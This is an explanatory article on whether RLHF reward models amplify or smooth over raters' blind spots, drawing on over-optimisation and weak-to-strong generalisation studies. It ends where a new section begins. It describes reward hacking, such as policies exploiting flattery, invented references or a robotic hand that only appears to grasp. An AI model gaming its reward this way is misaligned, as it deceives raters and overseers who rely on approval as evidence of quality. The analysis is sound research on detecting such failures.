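# Do learned reward models amplify or smooth over human raters' blind spots?

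## How rater judgments become a reward model, and where errors can grow or shrink

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, an estimate of how much people would favour that answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and then train a large language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model in training is called the policy, a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The people who judge answers are called raters. They include annotators, whom companies pay to compare answers, and users, who judge answers to their own prompts.

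Raters make some mistakes at random and others predictably. A hurried annotator may favour the longer of two answers, and a user may favour the one that agrees with him. Raters have a blind spot when they predictably overrate a recognisable kind of answer. RLHF puts a reward model between the raters and the policy, and that model can pass a blind spot on unchanged, amplify it or smooth it over.

### From comparisons to scores

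*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the usual procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and the developers fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, the developers optimise the fine-tuned model against the reward model.

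Each comparison records only a prompt, two answers and the winner. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset with participants from 75 countries. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. It was also longer and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of the method, because the reward model has to infer the reasons for a preference, and their relative weight, from patterns across similar examples. The labels also depend on the conditions under which raters worked, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says include instructions, cultural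 context and time pressure. It also warns that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

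Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a fraction p of raters prefers A, the corresponding score gap is r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, if 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Only gaps have meaning, because adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

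Developers fit the network by adjusting its parameters to maximise the average of ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the preference data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this moves the reward model's win probabilities toward the win rates among the human labels. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, a perfect fit would therefore predict a 60–40 split, neither correcting nor exaggerating the raters' leaning. Real fits are less exact. Many pairs have only one label, and the same network has to score them all, so its score for any one answer also depends on the labels for answers that are similar in the features the network represents.

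### Optimising the policy

Once the reward model is built, raters have no further part in training unless someone collects new data, mostly because the policy writes too many answers for them to judge. In one training run for clinical counselling, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote 512 answers at each of 200 steps, more than 100,000 in all. The reward model was based on the judgments of clinical psychologists, and nobody would pay psychologists to read that many replies. The policy also changes during training, so no rater has compared the answers it writes at step 150. The raters' beliefs therefore reach the policy only through the reward model's scores.

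Developers can use the scores in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and a larger N means a harder search for high reward. The search is mild at N = 2, but at N = 1,000 it will turn up answers that the policy would seldom write on its own.

The other way is to change the policy itself, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the trained policy writes, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy; the average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

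average reward − τ × KL divergence

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × r), with β = 1/τ, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β is the tilt strength. Together, N, KL divergence and β serve as measures of optimisation pressure, that is, of how hard developers push the policy toward high reward.

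Under this form, when two answers differ in score by a gap g, optimisation multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one against the other by exp(β × g). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a small gap can then shift a great deal of probability when β is large, so even the 0.41 gap that corresponds to a 60% preference can produce a lopsided policy. An answer that the starting policy would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

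### Shared errors and reward-model-only errors

Liu and colleagues define the reward model's error as the difference between its score for an answer and the answer's true, unobserved usefulness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call nearly the same quantity the proxy gap. They use it to explain reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward while its answers get worse by the standard the developers care about. For blind spots a single gap is too coarse, because it leaves out what raters themselves would make of the answer. With all three quantities on one scale, the gap splits in two:

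score − quality = (approval − quality) + (score − approval)

Approval here means the score that would reproduce the raters' own choices. The first bracket is the raters' error, and the second is the difference between the reward model and the raters.

A shared error is a mistake that raters and the reward model both make. Suppose a policy backs a false medical claim with a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. Raters with a few minutes per comparison favour the answer without looking up the paper, and the reward model fitted to their choices scores such answers highly. A policy that exploits this error will win more human approval while quality falls, so new ratings from the same raters will look like progress.

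A reward-model-only error is a mistake that the reward model makes but raters would not. For example, if good answers in the preference data happen to contain a stock phrase, the reward model may give credit for the phrase itself. A policy that puts the phrase into every sentence would then score well but annoy readers. Liu and colleagues describe this sort of failure in repetitive, verbose or stylistically exaggerated answers that reward models score well and people judge poorly.

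Reward-model-only errors and shared errors need different remedies. Developers can address a reward-model-only error by showing the policy's new answers to ordinary raters, recording the rejections and refitting the reward model. For a shared error, the same procedure adds more labels with the same mistake. Finding a shared error takes a better check than the original raters can provide, such as an expert with more time, a reference answer or a program that runs the code. Whether an error is shared also depends on the rater. With the same reward model and the same answer, an invented reference is a shared error if the annotator has three minutes to judge it, but a reward-model-only error if a librarian has an afternoon.

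If the raters err and the reward model does not, the second bracket is negative and offsets the first, so the reward model smooths over the raters' blind spot.

### Three stages and three rates

Raters' blind spots can grow or shrink when developers fit the reward model to preference data, when the reward model scores answers unlike those in the data, and when developers optimise answers for high scores.

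During fitting, the reward model may attach the raters' preference to the wrong feature. Raters who favour well-researched answers will often pick long ones, and a network that detects length more easily than research may reward length itself. Wang and colleagues argue that combining many human criteria into one number favours such easily measured traits. Fitting can also shrink a bias. If raters overrate a subtle kind of argument that the network cannot distinguish from similar ones, the model spreads the extra credit thinly over all of them.

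A reward model has to extrapolate to score unfamiliar answers. Raters may overrate a confident tone only on questions they cannot check, such as those on tax law, and not in simple arithmetic. If the reward model learns to reward confidence in general, it will overrate confident answers in arithmetic too, widening the blind spot. The blind spot narrows instead if the model rewards confidence only when an answer resembles the original data in wording or topic. Accuracy on held-out preference data is little help in detecting either effect when those data come from the old policy because, as Liu and colleagues stress, good predictions on one distribution of answers do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that optimisation produces.

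Even a reward model that is accurate on average scores some answers too highly, and optimising for the highest score selects those answers more often than chance would. But how much a blind spot grows depends on more than its own reward gap. If careful answers earn more reward than flattering ones and the policy can write both, optimisation may reduce flattery even though raters have a weakness for it. A strong KL penalty keeps any change small.

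Comparing three rates shows where a blind spot grew or shrank. For prompts containing a user's false belief, the rates are how often raters choose an answer that endorses the belief over one that corrects it, how often the reward model scores the endorsing answer higher, and how often the optimised policy writes an endorsing answer. The reward model has amplified the blind spot before optimisation begins if it favours the endorsing answer more often than the raters do, and smoothed it over if it does so less often.

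Raters can split on a single pair, whereas a reward model always ranks one answer first. If 60% of raters prefer the endorsing answer on every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model will rank it first on every pair, but its predicted probability, σ of the reward gap, will still be 60%. Counting winners would therefore suggest that the reward model amplified the raters' preference from 60% to 100%, while comparing probabilities would show no change. The policy's rate also needs to be compared with the starting policy's rate, because 60% could be a rise from 5% or a fall from 80%.

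### Inheritance or averaging

Before looking at any measurements, one could reasonably expect the reward model to make matters worse or to make them better.

The argument that reward models worsen raters' errors starts with the preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates how stressful working conditions could bias raters. The paper proposes a hypothesis and reports no measurements, but its arithmetic applies to any systematic bias. If 20% of labels come from raters in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, this produces a reward gap of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the gap.

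The way developers use the reward model can also make blind spots worse. A tired annotator who usually misses invented references will still catch one now and then. The reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and the training process can query it hundreds of thousands of times at little expense. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can often gain reward more easily by exploiting an evaluator's blind spot than by giving better answers. On this view, the reward model turns an inconsistent human weakness into one the policy can reliably exploit.

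Pooling labels could also make a reward model a better judge than the typical rater who supplied its data. Suppose a polished wrong answer fools 30 raters in 100, and a different 30 each time. A policy that learned from one rater at a time would receive the wrong signal in three comparisons out of ten. A reward model fitted to all the labels scores the correct answer higher, so it ranks that answer first every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that independent deviations that average to zero fade as labels accumulate.

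If the 30 were 60, the same mechanism would amplify the error, because the reward model would rank the wrong answer first every time. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether most raters, or only some, make the mistake on that kind of answer. This is also why random rater errors do less harm than errors concentrated on one kind of answer. Even when most raters are right, pooling has limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on whom developers sampled and how they combined the labels. Raters who work under the same conditions also supply less information than the same number of independent raters would. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much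 information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF annotators, so the 48 only shows how sensitive the result is to correlation.

The same system can both smooth over and amplify a blind spot. Developers average the raters' judgments when they fit the reward model, and the policy exploits the reward model's errors later, during optimisation. The reward model could therefore halve a blind spot, and the policy could still end up with a larger one than the raters showed.

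### Reward models in 2026

Reward models trained on human comparisons no longer dominate language model training. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards, such as unit tests for code or answer checks in mathematics, as the current standard, but argue that preference models remain valuable for open-ended tasks where nobody can verify or fully specify quality. Liu and colleagues also regard the two as complements, since a program that checks answers doesn't measure tone or helpfulness.

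Laboratories report handling such tasks differently. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it did not use conventional scalar reward models. Instead, the policy itself scores answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), which DeepSeek says requires only a minimal set of human annotations. NVIDIA has kept more of the older method. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, and a later RLHF stage aims to improve instruction-following and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's generative reward model, a language model trained on human preference data and some synthetic safety data to judge pairs of answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe, with a judge that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and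 Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and used RLHF as the main method for training what it calls an alignment teacher.

NVIDIA's researchers cite work in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. That would help mainly with errors that the reward model makes but the raters don't. A judge that learns from human comparisons can still learn the raters' mistakes, even if it reasons well. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI judge replaces the raters, the reward signal takes on the judge's own blind spots and linguistic biases.

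## What over-optimisation curves measure, and what they leave out

Optimising a policy harder for a high reward-model score usually makes its answers better at first and worse later. Researchers call the decline over-optimisation. They chart it by plotting optimisation pressure against a measure of the answers that they trust more than the reward model's score. What the curve can show about raters' blind spots depends on that measure.

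### Human judges of Reddit summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used people as the judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The OpenAI team collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train policies of two sizes by RLHF. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times that size that had only been trained to imitate human examples.

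To find out how much optimisation the reward model could withstand, the team then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it with different KL penalties, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the original authors'. Under light optimisation, raters liked the summaries more. Under heavier optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest, the model's predictions correlated negatively with human preferences. Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 was enough to raise the trained policy's KL divergence from its starting point to 19.0 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), up from 3.8. The paper also includes summaries from a policy at 250 nats, which are long, poor and full of quirks but still convey the rough gist of the post.

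That late collapse is an error of the reward model alone, since raters rejected what it scored highly. Stiennon and colleagues also found a milder error of the same kind, in which the reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other raters and the larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, raters preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. When the edit made it longer, raters and the reward model were almost level, at 88.6% and 89.2%, according to an appendix whose figures for shortening edits differ slightly from these.

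Human approval cannot expose the raters' own mistakes in the same way. In a critical post, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a commentator objected that the final judges were apparently the same people who had supplied the preference data, which comes close to testing a model on its training set. The team had trained and monitored the raters and compared their choices with the researchers' own. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. So the raters had no obvious blind spot that the researchers lacked, although both groups could have missed the same things.

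The team had reason to be careful because in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters liked summaries that copied text from the source, and their agreement with the researchers was low. According to Stiennon and colleagues, that training produced summaries that the raters considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor. A curve of those raters' approval against optimisation pressure would have shown the copying as an improvement.

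### A reward model in the raters' place

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

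Next they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy reward and the gold reward as they went. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measured optimisation pressure by d = √KL. For best-of-N the divergence follows from N alone, as ln N − (N − 1)/N, so best-of-1,000 corresponds to about 5.9 nats, or d ≈ 2.4. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

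best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they erode. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very near the start. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

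They explain the curve by two kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose first that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Some answers then score highly because they are good and others because the noise happens to favour them. The expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the expected gold reward is 80% of the proxy reward. Gold reward therefore still rises as proxy reward rises, so noise of this sort cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They associate noise with a lower α, and failures on unfamiliar answers with β.

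Larger proxies were over-optimised less. β shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. More preference data also raised gold rewards and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

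The KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent over-optimisation, did not help in this setting. At a given KL divergence it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also warn against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-N does for the same gain. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Later work also found the inverted U in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

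### What more preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, supply the rule for data that Gao and colleagues could not find. They propose that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow the policy.

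The derivation assumes a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so at best a policy can pick the best of those 2M. On average, the largest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln n), so the comparisons limit the gain to about σ√(2 ln 2M). A second argument limits the gain to σ√(2K), where K is the KL allowance, however much data is available. The lower of the two limits applies, so K should grow with log M. A smaller allowance wastes data, while a larger one risks over-optimisation with no possibility of further gain.

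To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and also reweighted a fixed pool of answers by the exponential tilt, the form of the best policy under a KL penalty. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Without label noise, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in every setting.

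With noisy labels the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%. Plain log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels and almost as well in the other cases, so the evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The theory also assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but the distributions were skewed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected.

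If the rule holds, the returns from extra preference data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. Even that is somewhat optimistic for a working developer, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward itself to find, for each proxy, the N at which gold reward peaked. A developer without a gold model would have to guess N. They trained no policy and used no human preferences, and they name both as next steps.

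### The gold model as rater

In both studies the gold model stands in for the raters, both labelling the training data and grading the result. The curves therefore measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, and leave out the gold model's own errors. Gold reward drops when a policy exploits something the proxy learned wrongly from the gold model. If the gold model itself overrates flattery, the proxy learns this from the labels, the policy flatters more, and gold reward rises.

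Gao and colleagues give an example in an appendix, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it selected an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, so the gold model correctly scored the worse answer lower. Out of 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". This wrong answer had a gold reward of 0.55, the highest on the gold curve for this riddle. The paper notes that results for single questions are noisy, so the example shows that a gold curve can count a mistake as an improvement, but not how often this happens.

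Gao and colleagues acknowledge, as their main limitation, that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, including cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended. Their example is an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The noise that Aouad and colleagues added to their labels doesn't simulate a blind spot, because it averaged out as data accumulated. It reversed 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset, but the reversals were random, and more likely the closer two answers were in gold reward. In this design a blind spot would have to be in the gold reward itself, and the proxy would then reproduce it more faithfully as it trained on more comparisons.

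The curves could also understate the errors they are meant to measure, which are those that reward models make and human raters don't. Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the proxies on the GPT-3 architecture, and they warn that reward models may have errors in common. If the proxy and the gold model both overrated something that people would dislike, human raters would catch the error, but it would not show up in the gold curve. This worry is weaker for Aouad and colleagues, who used a Llama-family gold model and Qwen-family proxies.

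### Two peaks

A made-up example shows how the raters' own error can move the best stopping point. Suppose that gold reward, standing for the raters' approval, follows the best-of-N formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and that true quality follows the same formula with α = 0.6:

approval = d(1 − 0.1d)

quality = d(0.6 − 0.1d)

| d | Approval | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
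| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 |

Approval ratings peak at d = 5 and quality at d = 3. Between the two, ratings rise from 2.1 to 2.5 while quality falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A developer who sees only the ratings can do no better than stop at their peak, which loses almost half of the available improvement in quality. At d = 6 the answers are no better than the starting policy's, but the ratings have barely dropped.

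The raters' error in this example is the difference between the two formulas, 0.4d, so the example assumes that raters overrate the policy's answers by an amount that grows in proportion to d from the first step of optimisation. It also assumes that approval and quality are measured on the same scale and lose the same amount, 0.1d², to the reward model's own failures. Nobody measured the quality curve, and the distances are unrealistic for best-of-N, where d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion draws per prompt.

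At the peak of approval, a small further step leaves approval unchanged, so if the raters' error is still growing, quality must already be falling. If the error has stopped growing, quality levels off along with approval, even though the ratings are too high. If optimisation is by then moving the policy away from the raters' blind spot, quality is still rising, and a developer who stops there has stopped too soon. The size of a blind spot therefore matters less for the stopping point than whether the policy is still moving into it.

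### Which errors the policy finds first

Errors that only the reward model makes might protect against errors it shares with raters. If a policy soon finds something that the reward model overrates and raters dislike, ratings fall early, and the developers stop or collect fresh labels before the policy has gone far into the raters' blind spots. The finding that small proxy reward models over-optimise sooner gives this idea some support. But the protection then depends on having a poor reward model. With larger proxies, approval peaks after more optimisation, which leaves the policy more room to exploit whatever raters and the reward model both overrate.

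Optimisation does not distinguish between the error a reward model shares with its raters and the error only the reward model makes, because it responds only to an answer's score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as an exponential tilt and argues that it can amplify a learned reward's departure from true quality. The noise calculation from Gao and colleagues extends to two errors. If quality has a variance of 1, each error has a variance of 0.25, and all three are independent and normal, then each extra point of proxy reward consists on average of 0.67 points of quality and 0.17 of each error. Both errors therefore grow from the start. A perfect copy of the raters would remove the reward-model-only error and raise the other shares to 0.80 for quality and 0.20 for the shared error.

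Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, and the order in which they appear then depends on how often the starting policy already makes each mistake and how much extra reward the mistake earns. If one answer in 20 contains an invented reference, ten draws will include at least one such answer 40% of the time. A strange string of text that fools only the reward model might turn up once in 10,000 answers, and best-of-N would need about 7,000 draws for an even chance of including it. Flattery, padding and confident guesses are common in ordinary model output, so best-of-N can find them in few draws. This is a reason to expect human raters' blind spots to appear early in optimisation, at least when the reward model has learned them.

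In the 2019 summarisation project, the policy came to copy heavily while its raters still approved. In the 2020 paper, differences in length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the model that only imitated examples, so the policy was benefiting from raters' taste for fuller summaries well before over-optimisation set in. Whether that taste was a mistake is debatable, because the right length for a summary depends partly on what the reader wants.

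A direct test would optimise a series of policies to different degrees against the same reward model and have two groups judge the answers: ordinary raters like those who supplied the preference data, and checkers who can catch what those raters miss, such as experts with time to look things up. If the policies exploit errors unique to the reward model before they exploit the raters' blind spots, the two groups' approval should peak at about the same d. If the checkers' approval peaked earlier, that would mean the policies had begun to exploit the blind spots while the ordinary raters' approval was still rising.

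Researchers could run a cheaper version with a gold model. When the gold model labels the pairs, they would add a bonus for a harmless, recognisable feature, such as a closing proverb. They would then train the proxies on those labels and grade the policies with and without the bonus. Repeating this with proxies of several sizes would show whether a better reward model makes the problem worse. If the protective effect is real, proverbs should stay about as rare as in the starting policy until the reward with the bonus peaks. Otherwise, they should become more common from the first few draws.

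## Strong models trained on weak or noisy labels

When Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of their labels at random, their reward models still improved with more comparisons. A learner can be more accurate than its labels if the mistakes in them follow no pattern it can detect. This is the best reason to expect a reward model to smooth over raters' errors, and whether it applies depends on where raters make mistakes as well as how many they make.

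### Thirty wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose every prompt has one right and one wrong answer, the reward model can tell them apart, and raters pick the wrong one in 30% of comparisons. If the mistakes are random, the right answer wins 70% of the time on every kind of prompt, and the reward model learns to score it ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the wrong one. Optimisation at strength β then multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(0.85β). A policy that starts out evenly split matches the raters' 70% at β = 1, but gives the right answer 93% of the time at β = 3 and 99% at β = 5.

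Now suppose raters make just as many mistakes, but all of them on tax questions, where a confident wrong answer fools everyone. If the reward model can recognise tax questions, it learns to score the wrong answer higher on them, and optimisation pushes the policy toward that answer. If it can't distinguish them from other prompts, it learns only that right answers win 70% of the time in the training data, so it scores right answers higher everywhere, including on tax questions.

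So a more capable reward model can reproduce the raters' errors more exactly. A model that only partly recognizes the questions raters get wrong can make even more errors than they do. Suppose that in every hundred prompts, raters prefer the wrong answer on all 30 tax questions, but the model can only pick out questions with legal vocabulary. That group contains the 30 tax questions and 20 others that raters judge correctly. Wrong answers win 60% of the comparisons in the group, so the model prefers the wrong answer on all 50.

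| Smallest group containing the tax questions that the model can pick out, per 100 prompts | Wrong labels in the group | Agreement with the raters' choices | Prompts where the right answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no distinction) | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 70 | 43% | 70% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 30 (tax questions only) | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A developer who ranked these models by accuracy on held-out preference data would put the exact copy of the raters first and the two best models last.

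Errors can also be concentrated in particular raters. If 30% of raters always choose wrongly and the others never do, a reward model that sees only prompts and answers cannot separate the two groups, however capable it is, so it learns the 0.85 gap. The stressed raters that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe pose the same problem, because preference datasets seldom record a rater's state.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

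How far real networks copy their labels' mistakes is an empirical matter. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI with small models in the place of fallible people. Their concern was that humans will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small "weak supervisor" on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger "strong student" on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model of the student's size on correct labels, and they treated its accuracy as a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered:

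gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment on recognising images, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42%, where a perfect copy of the supervisor would have recovered none.

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but nearly none of it with the smallest supervisors.

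Results were much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, which used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model was trained on half of the comparisons and labelled the other half, and a larger one was trained on those labels. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues leave open why this task differed from the language tasks. An extra round of fine-tuning on the text of the comparisons, without the preferences, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding a stopping rule brought recovery to 30% to 40%, but the rule relied on the correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels would not have.

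For reward modelling, the "correct" labels were human preferences. If OpenAI's raters favoured long answers, the ceiling model learned to favour them too, and a student that learned the same preference would score as having recovered part of the gap. The gold model imposed the same limitation on the over-optimisation curves. The result concerns how well a large reward model avoids copying a small model's errors, and leaves open whether any reward model avoids copying people's. The experiments also left out the reinforcement learning step, so no policy was optimised against the students' scores.

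### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data, as though it had learned the task first and then the supervisor's mistakes.

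Larger students, however, agreed with the supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. The tax example would suggest the opposite, since the more capable model there was the better mimic. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data. They warn against relying on this with human supervisors, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text by people who are impressed by confident prose, but on nothing comparable by people imitating a small network, so human blind spots may be among the easier errors for them to learn.

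Their additional experiments support the idea that the pattern of errors matters more than the number. In one, they built supervisors and students from the internal features of a single model answering science questions, and gave each supervisor only some of the student's features. The student could then reproduce every supervisor mistake exactly, and it did little better than its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the student did far better than its labels. The third version, the closest to RLHF, added random noise to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor without the noise, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

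Another experiment made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to the end of every question. Average recovery fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The team also flipped the labels of only the longest examples, an easy pattern to detect, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

One remedy, from Burns and colleagues, was to train the student on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own current best guess, which received up to three quarters of the weight in the largest models. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The method helps only where the student's own judgment, formed in pretraining, is better than the labels.

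Later work keeps the same design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three models and the same measure of recovery. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. It treats the two as having complementary knowledge and tests whether their similarity before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. If complementary knowledge produces the gain, a reward model should correct raters most where its pretraining taught it something they don't know, and least where it absorbed the same misconceptions from human text. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies reward models theoretically, with a larger two-layer network learning to estimate a reward from a smaller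 one. It discusses the hypothesis that such training brings out knowledge the student already has and adds no new abilities. None of these designs uses human raters as the weak supervisors, although Burns and colleagues proposed such a check, with third-graders supervising the strongest models.

### Adding a bias to correct labels

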